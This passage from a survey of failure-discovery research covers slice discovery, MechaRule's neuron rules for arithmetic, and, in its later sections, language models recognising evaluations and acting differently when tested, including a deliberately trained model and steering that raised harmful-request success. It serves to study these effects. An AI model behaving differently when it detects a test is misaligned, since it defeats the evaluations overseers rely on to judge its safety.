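*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to concept bottleneck models, whose answers depend on named concepts. For the images that the model misclassified, the method calculates how much the predicted class would change if each concept were set to present or absent. It keeps the concepts with the largest effects, groups the errors by the model's scores for those concepts, and reports which concepts define each group.

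The table compares this method with Domino on jointly trained bottleneck models. For each planted failure, the researchers took the discovered group that matched it best and counted how many of that group's ten most typical members belonged to the failure.

| Images | Planted failures | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | landbirds on water, waterbirds on land | 62% | 83% |
| Faces | men with blond hair, women with heavy make-up | 64% | 84% |
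| Pets | cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 86% | 91% |
| Pairs of digits | 1 and 1 without the usual red colour, 2 and 2 | 41% | 100% |

These percentages are not comparable with Domino's 36%, which is the share of settings in which it succeeded. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains why researchers often report this kind of precision. A method may split one failure into several groups or merge two failures into one, so the number of failures it is counted as finding depends on the rule for matching groups to failures.

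The comparison also favours CB-SLICE because the concept lists for the birds and the digits already included the background and the colour red. On those images, the method identified which listed concepts were causing errors, but it did not discover a cue missing from the list.

It found combinations that the researchers had not planned. In one group, the model mistook landbirds for waterbirds after wrongly predicting that they were medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds, as were nearly 100% of those pictured with a lake. The background alone doesn't explain these errors, because the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. A tester who had listed both size and background might never have thought of combining them.

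*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports better precision than Domino, which consistently came second, on a public collection of 886 planted settings. But success with planted failures may not carry over to real ones. *HiBug2* (2025) points out that nobody has a correct list of a real model's error groups. In one of its experiments, repairing one group also improved accuracy on groups that overlapped with it, which suggests that several groups can come from the same fault.

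All these methods need examples of failure. If the traffic-sign test set has no image with a given triple of severe conditions, there are no errors under that triple to group, even if the classifier always fails there. Slice discovery can therefore name a neglected condition only if it already occurs in the data. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security.

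### Rules attached to single neurons

A language model may also fail because it uses a heuristic, a shortcut that works only for some inputs. Earlier research suggested that language models do arithmetic with many small heuristics, such as neurons that respond to numbers ending in 0, instead of one exact procedure. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) presents MechaRule, which looks for influential neurons and writes a rule for when each one matters.

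MechaRule starts with problems the model got right and problems it got wrong. People supply some yes-or-no properties of the problems. Another language model compares the successes with the failures and proposes more properties, such as "the first number is divisible by 3". Software then learns rules that use these properties to separate right answers from wrong ones.

MechaRule then ablates neurons by replacing their values with averages. Testing every neuron separately would take too long, so it ablates whole groups. If ablating a group has little effect, MechaRule drops that group. Otherwise, it splits the group in two and repeats the test until single neurons remain. For each remaining neuron, it learns another rule that predicts which answers ablating that neuron will change.

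Sovrano and colleagues applied MechaRule to arithmetic problems with two numbers up to 299. They counted a rule as good if its correlation with the actual changes was at least 0.70 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance) on problems not used to learn it.

| Model | Accuracy | Influential neurons found | Neurons with a good rule | Wrong answers that some ablation corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 72.8% |
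| Qwen2, 1.5 billion | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 48.6% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 11.7% |

For every problem a model had answered correctly, ablating at least one of these neurons made the answer wrong. Each corrected answer may depend on ablating a different neuron, and the developer would have to know which one, so these corrections don't repair the model.

The larger Qwen2 model correctly labelled 61.5% of 1,024 sentence pairs from the grammar test on which the 100 copies of BERT had differed widely. MechaRule found rules for 29 neurons, and the rules for 23 of them were good on new pairs. For 48.2% of the model's errors, at least one ablation gave the right answer.

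A developer would learn from a rule such as "the result is between 175 and 200" when an answer depends on a particular neuron. The rule doesn't establish that the model uses a heuristic for those results, because ablating a neuron can also disturb other computations. Sovrano and colleagues say that a rule is evidence of an interpretable trigger but doesn't prove that the underlying mechanism follows it. The developer can still use the rule to write new problems with results just inside and outside the range.

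The experiments also partly show how much the internals contributed. Across six runs, which included a second task, MechaRule found 399 neurons that had good rules when it started from rules about the model's behaviour, but only 124 when it started from deliberately scrambled rules. It found 342 when it started without rules and grouped the problems by the model's internal values, so the internals were enough to locate most of these neurons.

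Describing the trigger in words still required the list of properties. If the list doesn't include "the sum requires carrying a digit", MechaRule may find a neuron that matters in those cases without being able to describe them. The search can also miss neurons. It used about 2% as many ablations as an exhaustive search and found 129 of the 133 strongest neurons that the exhaustive search identified, but only 66% of all the influential ones.

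### Real use, the condition every test omits

A test set can include fog, rare diseases and unusual grammar, but it can't include real use, because every case in it is part of a test. This makes no difference to a traffic-sign classifier if the images are the same. But a language model reads long instructions and conversations that may indicate whether they come from a test, and it may respond differently in tests as a result.

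Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or represented internally, that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute that measures how reliably a model can distinguish tests from real use. The benchmark includes evaluations that developers currently report in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. It also measures how easily models recognise each evaluation as a test, which can help developers choose between evaluations.

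*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) says that leading models can often recognise tests, and that this has already affected their assessment. It cites a 2026 Anthropic report describing an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

A model can represent information internally even when its answers are wrong. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) used reworded prompts from a benchmark of what models know about their own situation, and the rewording pushed a model's answers below chance. A probe trained only on the model's internal values for the original prompts still had an AUC of at least 0.98 on the reworded ones. But the researchers could train the probe only because they already suspected that this condition mattered.

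Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. However, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* found that awareness correlated strongly with results on a safety test across more than 30 open models, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.77 after allowing for model size. This can't show that awareness caused the results, since both may depend on how developers trained the models.

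### Changing the representation of "this is a test"

To look for a causal effect, researchers change the internal representation and run the test again. This is called steering. At a chosen layer, they replace the internal values h with

h′ = h + αv,

where v is a direction associated with tests and α is the strength of the change. One way to find v is to subtract the average internal values on prompts from real use from the average on test prompts. A negative α then makes the model's internal state less like its state during a test, while the prompt stays the same.

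Hua and colleagues tried this on a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), steering made the model behave more as it did in real use, even though the prompt still contained a sign that it was a test. Steering can therefore expose a difference that researchers deliberately created, but this result doesn't show how often ordinary models have such a difference.

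*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* also steered open models that had no such special training. In one set of results, the AUC for distinguishing tests from real use fell by 0.123, and the success rate of harmful requests rose by 7.5 percentage points, which is only 15 requests in a sample of 200. In another, the AUC rose by 0.009 and the success rate fell by 2.5 points, so the effect is far from uniform.

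Steering in the opposite direction can make models mention tests more. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found this in the Olmo3 and Qwen3 model families at every training stage it examined, though the size of the effect depended on the model. Strong steering sometimes produced empty or meaningless output. A change in a safety score means little if the model has stopped giving coherent answers, so researchers also have to measure its general abilities.

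*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal* raises the more serious objection that the direction v may overlap with other representations that affect safety directly. If steering changes both the model's evaluation awareness and its refusals, the change in awareness may not have caused the change in refusals.

Suppose two numbers describe a model's internal state, the first for recognising a test and the second for the tendency to refuse. Test prompts average (3, 2) and prompts from real use average (1, 1). The second number may be higher for test prompts because they contain more harmful requests. Subtracting the difference, v = (2, 1), from the model's internal state lowers the tendency to refuse by 1, even if recognising a test has no influence on refusal.

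Evidence suggests that such overlaps are common. The same paper cites research in which steering for other properties changed how often harmful requests succeeded, because the steering directions overlapped with one for refusal. *SteeringSafety* (2025) tested five steering methods on three model families and found side effects in many areas. Social behaviours deteriorated by up to 76%, and steering against false statements shifted some models' political views unpredictably.

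In the example, a researcher could remove the refusal part of v and steer with (2, 0) instead. If refusals still fell, recognition would be a more likely cause. In a real model, this check requires knowing every other direction that affects the result, and those directions may not keep their meaning on unfamiliar prompts. A researcher could also apply the same steering to prompts from real use. If the model already treats these prompts as real, steering has little test recognition to remove, so a similar fall in refusals would point to overlap with refusal. Without such checks, a lower refusal rate after steering is a reason to doubt the original test score, but it doesn't show how often the model would refuse in real use.
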